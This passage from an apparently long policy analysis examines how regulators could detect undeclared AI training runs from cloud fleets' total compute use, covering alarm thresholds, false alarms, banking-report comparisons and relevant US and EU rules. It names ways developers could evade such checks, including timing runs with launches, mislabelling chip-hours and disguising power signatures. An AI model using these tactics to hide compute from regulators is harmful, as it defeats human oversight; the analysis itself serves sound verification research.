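| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. As with fleet charts, 10^26 runs look manageable, but 10^25 runs may not be. Here, though, small runs are hard to find because there are so many suspects, and daily variation hardly matters. The estimates cover only the United States, assume that inspectors can trust the meters, and leave out chips that run on their own generators.

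### Balancing instead of watching for change

Parshall also compares the two ways of finding a hidden load, using measurements from the Caltech campus. On a substation meter carrying about 1 megawatt, ordinary equipment caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, enough to hide 16 chips switching on. Subtracting the readings of meters further down the network left unexplained variation of only 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt jump was five to seven times the typical variation, even during the day. Parshall says AI wrote the appendix containing the detailed analysis, which covers only one well-instrumented campus. The principle is still sound, because a balance removes the variation in lawful demand, which is the largest obstacle for a chart of total compute use.

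A cloud provider could draw up a balance too:

unexplained chip-hours = installed chips × hours − recorded work − recorded idle time − recorded repairs

Installed capacity corresponds to the plutonium that enters a plant. A provider with one million chips has 24 million chip-hours to account for each day, and a 10^26 run on 32,500 of those chips would use 780,000 of those hours, or 3.25%. If the provider's records normally accounted for all but 0.5% of the hours, leaving out the run would create an obvious gap within a day. Growth would not matter, since new chips are added to installed capacity when they arrive. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in solution. But nobody has published figures on how closely a provider's records balance, so the 0.5% is only an illustration.

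A provider hiding its own run could still falsify the records, for example by listing busy chips as idle or under repair. An inspector could compare those entries with power readings. Parshall's estimate of about 1 kilowatt per H100, before cooling, implies that 32,500 chips would draw about 32 megawatts while training, far more than when idle. Parshall suggests that grid records, combined with power monitoring inside declared facilities, could put tight limits on hidden computing at those facilities, but leaves the calculation to future work.

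The larger weakness is that a balance finds only work that is missing from the records. If a customer rents and pays for 32,500 chips but tells no regulator about the training run, the provider's records account for every chip-hour but don't show that the hours went into a reportable run. In plutonium accounting, the operator declares what went in and what came out, and physics requires the difference to be zero. No similar law fixes how many chip-hours customers should want on a given day, so the baseline of a compute chart is a forecast of demand, and a departure from it may mean only that the forecast was wrong.

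A balance is therefore most useful when the provider itself might be hiding a run, because an inspector could use it to check that the reported total is complete. If the suspect is a customer, the provider already has a complete total, so only a chart could help.

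## What false alarms cost: rare violations, lawful surges and investigations

Someone has to investigate every alarm on a chart of total compute use. The chart in the earlier calculations produces one false alarm every 938 days on average, but a regulator would watch many charts. Twenty charts, for example covering five providers with four regions each, would produce about eight false alarms a year (20 × 365 / 938).

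Suppose developers start one undeclared run a year and the charts detect 90% of such runs. The regulator then receives an average of 0.9 real alarms and 7.8 false ones a year, so about one alarm in ten is real.

### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' theorem gives the same result in a more general form:

P(run | alarm) = P(run) × P(alarm | run) / [P(run) × P(alarm | run) + P(no run) × P(alarm | no run)]

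Twenty charts have 80 three-month periods a year between them, and a run starts in one of these, so P(run) for one chart over three months is 1/80, or 1.25%. P(alarm | run) is 90%, and P(alarm | no run) is 1 − exp(−91/938), or 9.3%. The formula then gives a P(run | alarm) of 11%. This is slightly more than one in ten, mainly because repeated false alarms in the same period are counted only once.

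The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common undeclared runs are, which nobody knows. It would be 37% with five undeclared runs a year, but about 1% with one every ten years. If the chart deterred developers from hiding runs, each alarm would therefore be less likely to be real.

Raising the threshold can remove most of these false alarms. For half of all alarms to be real, each chart would need to average about 8,100 days between false alarms, which is slightly stricter than the 5% yearly limit in nuclear safeguards. Either standard would delay detection by a few more days for a run that adds one standard deviation, but by about nine more months for a 10^26 FLOP run in a fleet of ten million chips.

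Computer security has had the same problem for decades. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion can mislabel only one innocent record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are real.

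Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggest that most lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false. Axelsson believes that a security officer would likewise learn to ignore a detector that is mostly wrong, even with time to investigate every alarm, though no experiments had tested this in computer security. If this is right, eight false alarms a year could do harm even though a regulator could easily investigate them all. The officer in Axelsson's example would at least see real intrusions regularly, whereas a compute regulator might wait years for a first real case.

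### Lawful surges

The false alarms above come from chance alone. Nuisance alarms, which have a real but lawful cause, are likely to be more common. Causes include a product launch, a new data centre or a declared run that uses more chips than the provider subtracted.

If each of the twenty charts raises two nuisance alarms a year, the regulator receives 40 of them in addition to the 7.8 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real falls from one in ten to about one in 54. Raising the threshold from 5 to 9.3 would cut false alarms from 7.8 a year to 0.1, but if all 40 nuisance alarms remained, only one alarm in 46 would be real.

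A higher threshold has so little effect because many lawful surges are larger than the run and last just as long. A new site with 200,000 H100-equivalents would raise the total of a five-million-chip fleet by 4%, about six times as much as a 10^26 run over 90 days. The new site would pass any threshold that the run could pass in time, and would do so sooner. A higher threshold does help prevent false alarms from brief surges. For example, three days at three standard deviations above the baseline add about 7.5 to the running sum, enough to pass a threshold of 5 but not one of 9.3.

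US rules on money laundering show a similar pattern. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, doubling both limits would have cut the cash reports by 65% in 2018 but the suspicious-activity reports by only 21%. The comparison is loose, because a dollar limit applies to one transaction, while a chart's threshold applies to an accumulated sum. Still, in both cases, raising the limit removes few of the cases that were well above the old one.

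Companies that monitor their own cloud bills already deal with nuisance alarms. The FinOps Foundation's *Anomaly Management* warns that a planned launch can trigger an alert, such as a new training environment in an account that had never spent much before. It advises engineers to announce such launches in advance, and teams to record why they took no action on an alert, using categories such as new services, performance tests and customer peaks. A compute regulator could keep the same record. After a year or two, it would know how many nuisance alarms to expect, which it cannot learn from public data today.

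Advance notice would also give developers a chance to hide undeclared runs. Axelsson repeats an old rule from people who guard against burglars, that an intruder should strike during normal business, when guards are used to false alarms. A developer could likewise start an undeclared run in the week of an announced product launch, when the provider would already have an explanation for the rise in compute use.

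### Evidence from banking

Banks have the longest experience of reporting suspicious customers to a government. In the United States, they report to FinCEN, an office of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

Few of these reports start a criminal case. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency (IRS) traced 11.7% of the investigations they opened to some kind of bank filing, and nine-tenths of those to a suspicious-activity report. FinCEN does not say how many investigations that was. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates about 275, based on the average number of investigations in earlier years. That would be one investigation for every 17,500 suspicious-activity reports. But the estimate covers only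 one agency, and Anthony writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to abolish the reporting system.

The reports look much more useful once a case is open. In 88.6% of the investigations the tax agency opened, banks had filed at least one report linked to the main suspect. Anthony concludes that investigators could get the same information with a warrant after they notice a crime. FinCEN treats the same statistic as evidence that the data are valuable and adds that the FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to such reports in 2025. Neither figure shows how many of those cases would have failed without the reports.

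*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that 19 American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports with the government, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank that kept records, investigators followed up on 4% of the reports. At that rate, roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. At banks that recorded the type of alert, 18% of alerts concerned payments split to avoid a report.

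Germany publishes figures for a later stage. Its financial intelligence unit received 374,693 reports of suspicion in 2025, 41% more than the year before (Boffa, 2026, *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*). A Bavarian association of cooperative banks, which wants a narrower duty to report, says that the unit sent 67,024 analyses to prosecutors and that 1,669 cases led to measures under criminal procedure (Genossenschaftsverband Bayern, 2026, *Verdachtsmeldepflicht auf wesentliche Vorgänge begrenzen*). That is one case for every 225 reports, though some cases from 2025 may still produce results.

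More reports did not lead to more analyses. The Financial Intelligence Unit's *Jahresbericht 2024* records 265,708 reports and 87,731 analyses passed on. For every 100 reports received, the unit passed on 33 analyses in 2024 and 18 in 2025. The fall shows how easily the number of reports can grow beyond what investigators use, but it does not prove that the extra reports were worthless, because the unit had become more selective.

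Banks' incentives explain much of the volume of suspicious activity reports (SARs). Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, writes that regulators have punished banks for missing or late reports but never seriously for filing too many. According to Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985 and few banks complied, but reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A former tax investigator quoted in Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* recalls that many reports described unusual but lawful conduct, the banking equivalent of nuisance alarms. FinCEN (2026) has proposed a rule that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk activity.

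The costs are large but hard to measure. The Bank Policy Institute found that the 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this kind of compliance. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion for the whole American financial sector in 2022, and Anthony cites a later one of $59 billion. Both estimates come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and cover much more than suspicious-activity reports. The time spent on a single report is also disputed. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares the government's estimate of 1.98 hours with 21.41 hours in a survey of banks.

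The banking figures are a poor guide to how many alarms a compute regulator would receive. Banks screen millions of customers, whereas twenty charts would produce about 50 alarms a year. Egan and Heim expect even customer checks to be a light burden on cloud providers, because only a few customers rent enough chips to matter. The share of reports that investigators follow up also differs from the share that are true, since investigators may lack the time to pursue a real crime. Banking is a better guide to incentives. If a law punishes providers for missed runs but not for needless reports, they will probably set their thresholds low and report every alarm. Investigating an alarm on a fleet's total could also take longer than investigating a bank's report, because only the bank's report names a customer.

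### Choosing a threshold by cost

A regulator could choose the threshold h by adding two costs:

yearly cost = false alarms per year × cost of each + undeclared runs per year × days of delay × cost of a day's delay

For a run that adds one standard deviation to daily compute use, raising the alarm threshold h by one unit adds two days of delay and makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. With one undeclared run a year, the combined cost of false alarms and delay is lowest when a year's false alarms cost about as much as two days of delay.

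The best threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. The table below assumes twenty charts, one undeclared run a year that adds one standard deviation to one of the totals, and harm of $1 million for each day the run continues. It compares three responses:

- A query to the provider costs $10,000. This is about five times the cost of the 21 hours that banks report, at $100 an hour, because the provider has to search many customers' records.
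- An inspection costs $200,000, enough to pay ten specialists for a month and cover their travel.
- A suspension of service costs $5 million. German banks usually block a customer's account for three days after a report, according to Genossenschaftsverband Bayern. Three days without 32,500 chips would cost a customer about $4.7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

| Response to an alarm | Best h | False alarms per year | Detection delay | Yearly cost at best h | Yearly cost at h = 5 |
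|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.1 | 167 | 5 days | $6.3 million | $10.4 million |
| Inspection | 4.8 | 10 | 10 days | $11.8 million | $11.9 million |
| Suspension | 8.0 | 0.4 | 16 days | $18.2 million | $49.2 million |

The threshold of 5 used in the earlier calculations suits an inspection. It is too high for a query, which takes so little effort that sending three a week is worthwhile, and far too low for a suspension. At the lowest threshold, only about one alarm in 170 would be real, compared with seven in ten at the highest.

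The dollar figures are only illustrations, but the best threshold, h, is not very sensitive to them. If a false alarm becomes ten times as expensive relative to a day's delay, the best h rises by about 2.3 and the delay by less than five days. The figures matter more for smaller shifts. If the run raises the total by only half a standard deviation, the same tenfold change adds about 18 days to the delay. The rule also assumes that the response to an alarm stops the run at once. This overstates the value of a query, since a dishonest provider or customer could lie.

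Nuisance alarms hardly affect the best threshold, because most of them occur at any threshold, but they can determine whether the charts are worth using. Forty a year would add $0.4 million if each led to a query, $8 million if each led to an inspection and $200 million if each led to a suspension. An undetected run would cost $90 million over its 90 days. Inspecting after every alarm would therefore be worthwhile, at about $20 million a year in total, but suspending service after every alarm would do more harm than the run.

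Inspections would no longer pay for themselves if undeclared runs were rare enough. With one run every ten years, undetected runs would cost an average of $9 million a year, while a system of charts and inspections would cost about $9.6 million.

That calculation ignores deterrence, which may be the main benefit. Parshall uses a simple condition from the theory of inspections. A rational developer will hide a run only if

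chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a developer has a 90% chance of being caught for an undeclared run, a penalty of just over a ninth of the gain is enough to deter it. That 90% must be the chance that an alarm sounds and an investigation then proves the run took place.

### Who pays

The cost rule adds together losses that fall on different people. If a hidden run were so dangerous that each day's delay cost $100 million, the rule would set the threshold for suspensions at about 3.5, which would produce 38 false suspensions a year. These would cost about $190 million, and innocent customers would bear most of it unless the government compensated them.

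False alarms can also harm customers whose service isn't interrupted. To explain a surge, a provider may have to tell the regulator that a particular company is preparing a product or has just rented a large cluster. Egan and Heim warn that rules which seriously reduce privacy would provoke an industry backlash, because AI developers' data are commercially sensitive. An innocent customer may also come under suspicion merely for heavy use, as some electricity customers did in Sacramento.

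Providers pay for the staff who answer queries, and may lose customers to rivals that no regulator monitors. The regulator pays its investigators, and each nuisance alarm distracts them from other evidence.

Under an international agreement, a false alarm could lead to an accusation against a government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists possible reactions to a serious violation, including sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. Nobody can sensibly quantify the harm of such a mistake. The cost rule would call for an extremely high threshold, but nuisance alarms would still occur, so an alarm on total compute use could not justify such measures by itself.

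It might also be unclear whom to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest using reports as evidence of who is at fault. A provider or host government will probably notice a violation before a foreign inspector does, so if it reports the customer, the customer is probably at fault, and if it stays silent, it may be complicit. That reasoning works if suspicious events are rare. If nuisance alarms are frequent, an honest provider that dismissed one could later look complicit, so its safest policy would be to report everything, as banks do.

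### Staged responses

Some verification research covers only detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, leave open what should follow a violation and what response would deter one. The usual way to handle false alarms is to start with a step that takes little effort and escalate only if suspicion remains. For ambiguous signs, Baker and colleagues propose starting with requests for clarification, then moving to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and finally temporary pauses of a cluster and partial penalties.

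A single chart could support such a sequence. Using the thresholds in the cost table, the regulator would send a query when the running sum passed 2.1, inspect when it passed 4.8, and consider a suspension when it passed 8.0. A run that adds one standard deviation would reach these levels after about 5, 10 and 16 days on average. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar waiting-time policies for computer networks, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Under these policies, the response to a signal can come later. Waiting removes chance alarms, but a new data centre would pass all three levels, as a run would.

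The regulator needs a different kind of evidence to separate lawful surges from hidden runs. One candidate is the power-meter test by Kimpson and colleagues, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.15% a day and a 13% miss rate against the best disguise. If a provider has to test ten sites for a day after each alarm, the chance of at least one false positive is about 1.5%.

The next table shows what happens to a year's alarms from twenty charts with a threshold of 5. It assumes that half of the 40 lawful surges involve training and that documents such as contracts and delivery records explain 80% of all lawful surges. It also assumes that every undeclared run uses the best disguise and that a false explanation hides one undeclared run in ten.

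| Stage | Chance variation | Lawful surges without training | Lawful training | Undeclared runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the chart | 7.8 | 20 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Still unexplained after a query | 7.8 | 4 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Power test finds training | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.70 |

The power test cuts the number of cases that need an inspection from 49 a year to five and raises the share that are real from 2% to 14%. It removes almost all the alarms caused by chance, but none of those caused by lawful training. A lawful training run raises total use and has the same rhythm as a hidden one, so the two signals are not independent in these cases. The inspector would still need customer records for the five remaining cases.

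The filters also cut the chance of catching an undeclared run from 90% to 70%, which raises the penalty needed to deter one from about a ninth of the gain to about two-fifths. At the same prices as before, and ignoring the cost of the meters, the two filters save about $8 million a year compared with inspecting after every alarm. But they let an extra 0.2 runs a year continue for about 80 more days, at a cost of $16 million. Filtering before an inspection is therefore worthwhile only if it wrongly clears fewer than about one undeclared run in ten. The case for filtering before a suspension is much stronger, because the same filters would save almost $220 million.

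If the regulator waited a week for the provider's answer, the delay would cost about another $6 million a year. The regulator could instead send the query and start the power test on the same day. It could also inspect a random sample of the alarms the filters had cleared, so that a developer could not rely on a good cover story.

A list of accepted explanations can also help hide a training run. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an operator who knows a facility's list of innocent frequencies can move a run's rhythm to one of them. A provider could similarly time a run to coincide with an expected launch or delivery, so an inspector should check how large a surge each explanation justifies, and not only whether an explanation exists.

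The chart can also be used to check a suspicion that began elsewhere. American tax investigators mostly use bank reports this way, since most of their cases involve such reports but few begin with one. Suppose a whistleblower's account gives a 20% chance that a particular provider has been hosting an undeclared run for the past month. If there was no run, chance variation and two lawful surges a year would give the provider's chart an 18% chance of an alarm in those 30 days, compared with 90% if there was a run. By Bayes' theorem, an alarm would raise the probability of a run from 20% to 56%. Without the whistleblower's account, only about 2% of such alarms would be real. If there was no alarm, the probability of a run would fall from 20% to 3%, provided the run was large enough for the chart to detect.

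## Laws and proposals that could use such an alarm

To act on an alarm about total compute use, a regulator needs a law that makes an undeclared training run an offence and a list of declared runs to subtract from the total. As of December 2026, the United States has no such federal law and no such list, and the European Union has only part of what a regulator would need.

### Duties tied to the size of a run

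Executive Order 14110 came closest to supplying data on both declared training runs and installed computing capacity. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, including planned ones. Owners of clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, had to report the clusters' location and computing power. With these reports, an official could have subtracted declared runs from a provider's total compute use and checked the total's growth against installed capacity. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal reporting duty has replaced it.

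California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, but they don't have to announce when or where a run begins. California therefore has no register of runs, and a developer that kept a run secret would break the law only if it neglected the duties that the run triggered.

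The EU comes closer to having a list. Developers must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission publishes the names of those it considers a systemic risk. The list doesn't show where or when a model was trained. The duty to notify also applies only to models offered on the EU market, so a training run in Frankfurt for a model sold only elsewhere would add to the cloud provider's total compute use without anyone having to declare it.

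An alarm would also be hard to use in the AI Act's procedures. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include a point of contact at the model's developer, but a fleet total doesn't identify a developer. The Commission's power to demand documents under Article 91 also applies to developers. Someone would have to trace the alarm to a customer before either article could be used. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a cloud company to do that or to report its fleet total.

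### What American providers must know about their customers

Executive Order 14110 also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required this and would also have required providers to verify foreign customers' identities. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order. American providers still have no general duty to check who rents their chips.

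Cloud providers do face a narrower restriction. Avellar and Grunewald explain that American companies and citizens may need a licence to help train a model for an entity based in a country under a US arms embargo if they know the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The restriction depends on what the provider knows. Under export guidance, "red flags" in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and a company may not deliberately avoid learning about them, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans.

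An unexplained surge might count as a red flag once the provider had traced it to a customer. This gives a cautious provider a reason not to keep a chart, because every alarm could later be used as evidence of what it knew. The ban on self-blinding probably doesn't require a company to build a new detector. A legislator who wanted providers to use charts would therefore have to require them, or protect providers that investigate alarms in good faith.

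For a long time, export controls did not apply to renting chips. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the Commerce Department decided that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud. The department confirmed the opinion in 2014. A company that could not lawfully import advanced chips could therefore rent the same chips in another country.

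The department began to close this gap in 2026 by asking for customers' names. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes certain chip exports conditional on the recipient screening out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list remote users located in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia or any of six other places.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in a country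 under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The aim, according to a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

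An operator abroad that begins to serve such customers on a large scale after delivery also needs a licence. One that already served them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The rule appears to leave out data centres inside the United States, since chips that never leave the country are not exported.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold for "significant" compute as an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Sixteen-bit arithmetic gives the same result, because doubling the number of bits halves the speed. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or four to five of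 Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks.

This is far below the thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than a year to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10^26. They make up 0.076% of a fleet of one million chips, and a fleet that size growing 2.6-fold a year adds that many chips every seven hours. With 3% daily variation, the best CUSUM chart would take about 590 days to detect them while raising a false alarm every 938 days. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it, but even with a threshold ten times higher, detection would take about 80 days.

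The low threshold is only part of the difficulty. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, a new customer with 760 of them would add 3.8% to the total, and a chart would detect the rise in about a week. The operator would still not know whether it had broken the rule, because that depends on who owns the customer. If a Chinese company took over 760 chips that an American company had just given up, the total would stay the same, but the operator would need a licence. A customer that had rented its chips before the chart began would be part of the baseline, so the chart would not detect it. The rule also counts the capacity customers can access, whether or not they use it, and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see. An operator therefore needs to record each customer's ownership, the chips it can use and, in some cases, what it uses them for.

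Morrison Foerster also points out that the threshold applies across "linked" data centres, which share work as a single system. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to serve the affected customers from separate equipment. The threshold would then apply to the total capacity of that equipment, which the operator could read from its inventory. Installed capacity doesn't fluctuate from day to day as use does, so a CUSUM chart would have no noise to filter out.

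### Checking customers and auditing what they receive

Supporters of customer checks want to stop a forbidden customer before it gets any chips, which no chart can do. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters collect the customer's ownership structure, the names of its directors and main shareholders, the intended use and the location of the chips. The exporter would then screen this information against government blacklists, and commercial software can already do much of the screening. Avellar and Grunewald rate the measure as moderately effective and not invasive, but accept that it works only at the time of sale and that a buyer can hide behind a company whose owners do not appear in the software's data.

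A further check compares a customer's declared use with its line of business. For example, a biology laboratory that rents an unusual amount of compute might warrant questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as having low effectiveness, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company in a suitable business.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a way to make sure that exporters carry out the checks. Accredited auditors would review each exporter's files, and a government platform would compare the files with licences and shipping records and flag any customer that had passed a size threshold without a file. The weak point, they acknowledge, is that exporters have to report who has passed the threshold, so an exporter that wanted to avoid scrutiny could leave a customer out.

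A fleet total could help here. If an auditor knows the total chip-hours a cloud provider sold, the hours of its listed customers should add up to that figure, and a missing customer would leave a gap. As with a nuclear material balance, this works only for customers whose use is large compared with the errors in the records. An error of 0.5% in a fleet of a million chips would be 5,000 chips, more than six times the threshold in the remote-access rule. To check compliance with that rule, an auditor would have to draw up a separate balance for each site or examine the customers' records directly.

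Avellar and Grunewald call the direct examination a "compute provisioning audit", in which an auditor checks how much capacity a cloud provider has given its customers. They had in mind a future rule limiting how much compute foreign providers could sell to customers outside the United States. They published the proposal a few months before the November rule, which limits sales to one group of such customers. They rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive. The audits are new, and the United States has no system for accrediting the auditors. They argue for private auditors because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and could not examine every provider itself.

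An audit of this kind would find one customer with 760 chips in a fleet of any size, if the records had not been falsified. It would not show whether the customer had trained a model. It would also reveal commercial information that a fleet total hides, including which companies rent from a provider and how quickly each is growing.

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to stand in for equipment already removed. One defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A count of chips by serial number would have included the replicas. Metering would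 have been more likely to expose them, because replicas do no work and draw no power. Inspectors should therefore compare a provider's inventory with its metered use.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Some proposals would go much further and require AI companies to account for all their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose verifying an agreed slowdown in AI development by checking how companies divide their compute among different kinds of work. Each company would log the GPU-hours, chip type, user, model and purpose of every workload. It would then classify the hours as capabilities research or other work, and publish the shares. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

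A company could move between those two states without changing its total use, so a fleet chart could not show whether the company was keeping the agreement. A detailed log is better for checking this.

The company makes the log's entries itself, though, and Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version is not robust enough, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to mislabel their work. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy adversarial pressure. If this means 6% of all the company's compute, the error for a company with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That may be acceptable for checking whether research has shrunk from 66% to 20%, but it is too large to rule out one hidden run. An auditor looking for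 such a run would have to search the individual entries.

The table compares these methods with an alarm on total use.

| Method | What it can detect | What others get to see | Dependence on the provider's honesty | If the provider is also the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on total use | A large, lasting rise from any cause | One figure a day | High, unless an outsider can check the figure | Misses a run on chips that were already busy |
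| Customer checks | Forbidden owners and suspicious buyers, before they get chips | Ownership and intended use | High, but audits can reduce it | Of no use, since there is no customer |
| Provisioning audits | Customers with more capacity than a rule allows | Each customer's capacity | Moderate, if auditors can compare records with equipment | Show how much the developer has, but not what it does with it |
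| Full compute accounting | Changes in what the chips are for | A detailed log for auditors, and shares for the public | High without strong auditing | Dean and Larsen designed it for this case |

Of the methods in the table, the alarm provides the least information and exposes the least customer data. Where the law already entitles an inspectorate to customers' records, as export controls increasingly do, total compute use is mainly useful for checking that those records are complete.

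### When the provider is the developer

Google trains its models on its own chips, so no outside cloud provider could report an undeclared run. Google could hide the run alone, because it would also calculate the compute total meant to reveal it. Undeclared runs are harder to hide when a developer rents chips, because an auditor can compare the developer's log with the provider's bills. Anthropic, for example, gets much of its computing from Amazon and Google. Their bills would show if Anthropic had left chips out of its log, but not if it had mislabelled what the chips were doing.

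Some developers have started to disclose such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations to monitor these measures and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. These evaluators would be far more likely to notice a large hidden run than anyone who saw only the company's total. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a developer intent on hiding a run would be the least likely to offer it. To detect such a run, an outside inspector has to rely on evidence from others, such as chip suppliers' delivery records and electricity meters.

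### Whether the size of a run still matters

All the rules based on FLOP assume that the models that matter most take the most compute to train. Kaplan's disclosure that the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations has weakened that assumption. The commentator backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, was based on the argument that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are now enough, each published improvement makes some unmonitored chips more dangerous.

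Fleet charts become less able to detect a run of a given capability as algorithms improve and fleets grow. By the estimates that Seferis and Fist cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. If a provider's fleet grew at that rate, a run that fills 3.25% of it this year would, for the same capability, fill only about 0.4% next year. With 3% daily variation, the detection delay for a 90-day run would rise from nine days to about 167. A regulator could lower the legal threshold every year to account for better algorithms, but the chart would still take longer to detect runs at the new threshold.

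Avellar and Grunewald note that the most worrying uses of compute, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not require an exceptionally large amount of it. They conclude that checks on how customers use compute should be one layer of enforcement, not the main safeguard against the most determined adversaries.

One alternative is to limit what models can do. Kaplan's essay responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each laboratory should commit to common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Loss tracks progress more directly than FLOP does, since it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the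 later stage where models learn to solve science problems and write code, and Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for this and other drawbacks. A cloud provider can count the chips a customer uses, but only the developer can measure the model's loss, so a limit on loss would not help find a model that the developer has not disclosed.

This is the best reason to keep compute as a first filter, which is how the AI Act already uses it. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as test results, the size of the training dataset and the number of business users. A threshold that misses some important models is still useful if regulators can use other evidence to cover them. But that evidence usually appears after a developer releases a model, so it does little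 to expose a small secret run.

The filter also has to serve two aims, and no single threshold can serve both for long. If the aim is to pick out the few richest developers, the threshold should rise as chips become more plentiful. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 for roughly this reason, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest tying the threshold for their line-of-business checks to the amount of compute the world produces each year. If the aim is to catch every model with a certain capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve.

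A company-wide threshold avoids part of the problem. A developer that needs only 5 × 10^25 operations for its final run may still use hundreds of thousands of chips for experiments, earlier attempts and serving customers, and it cannot easily hide that it is a large AI developer. SB 53 is already closer to this approach, because it adds a revenue test to its FLOP threshold, and Dean and Larsen's accounting would count all of a company's research compute, however small the individual runs. Customer-level records suit a company-wide threshold because they show who the large users are even when no single run stands out. A chart of the fleet's total is a poor fit, since it detects sudden rises, and these companies use a lot of compute all year.
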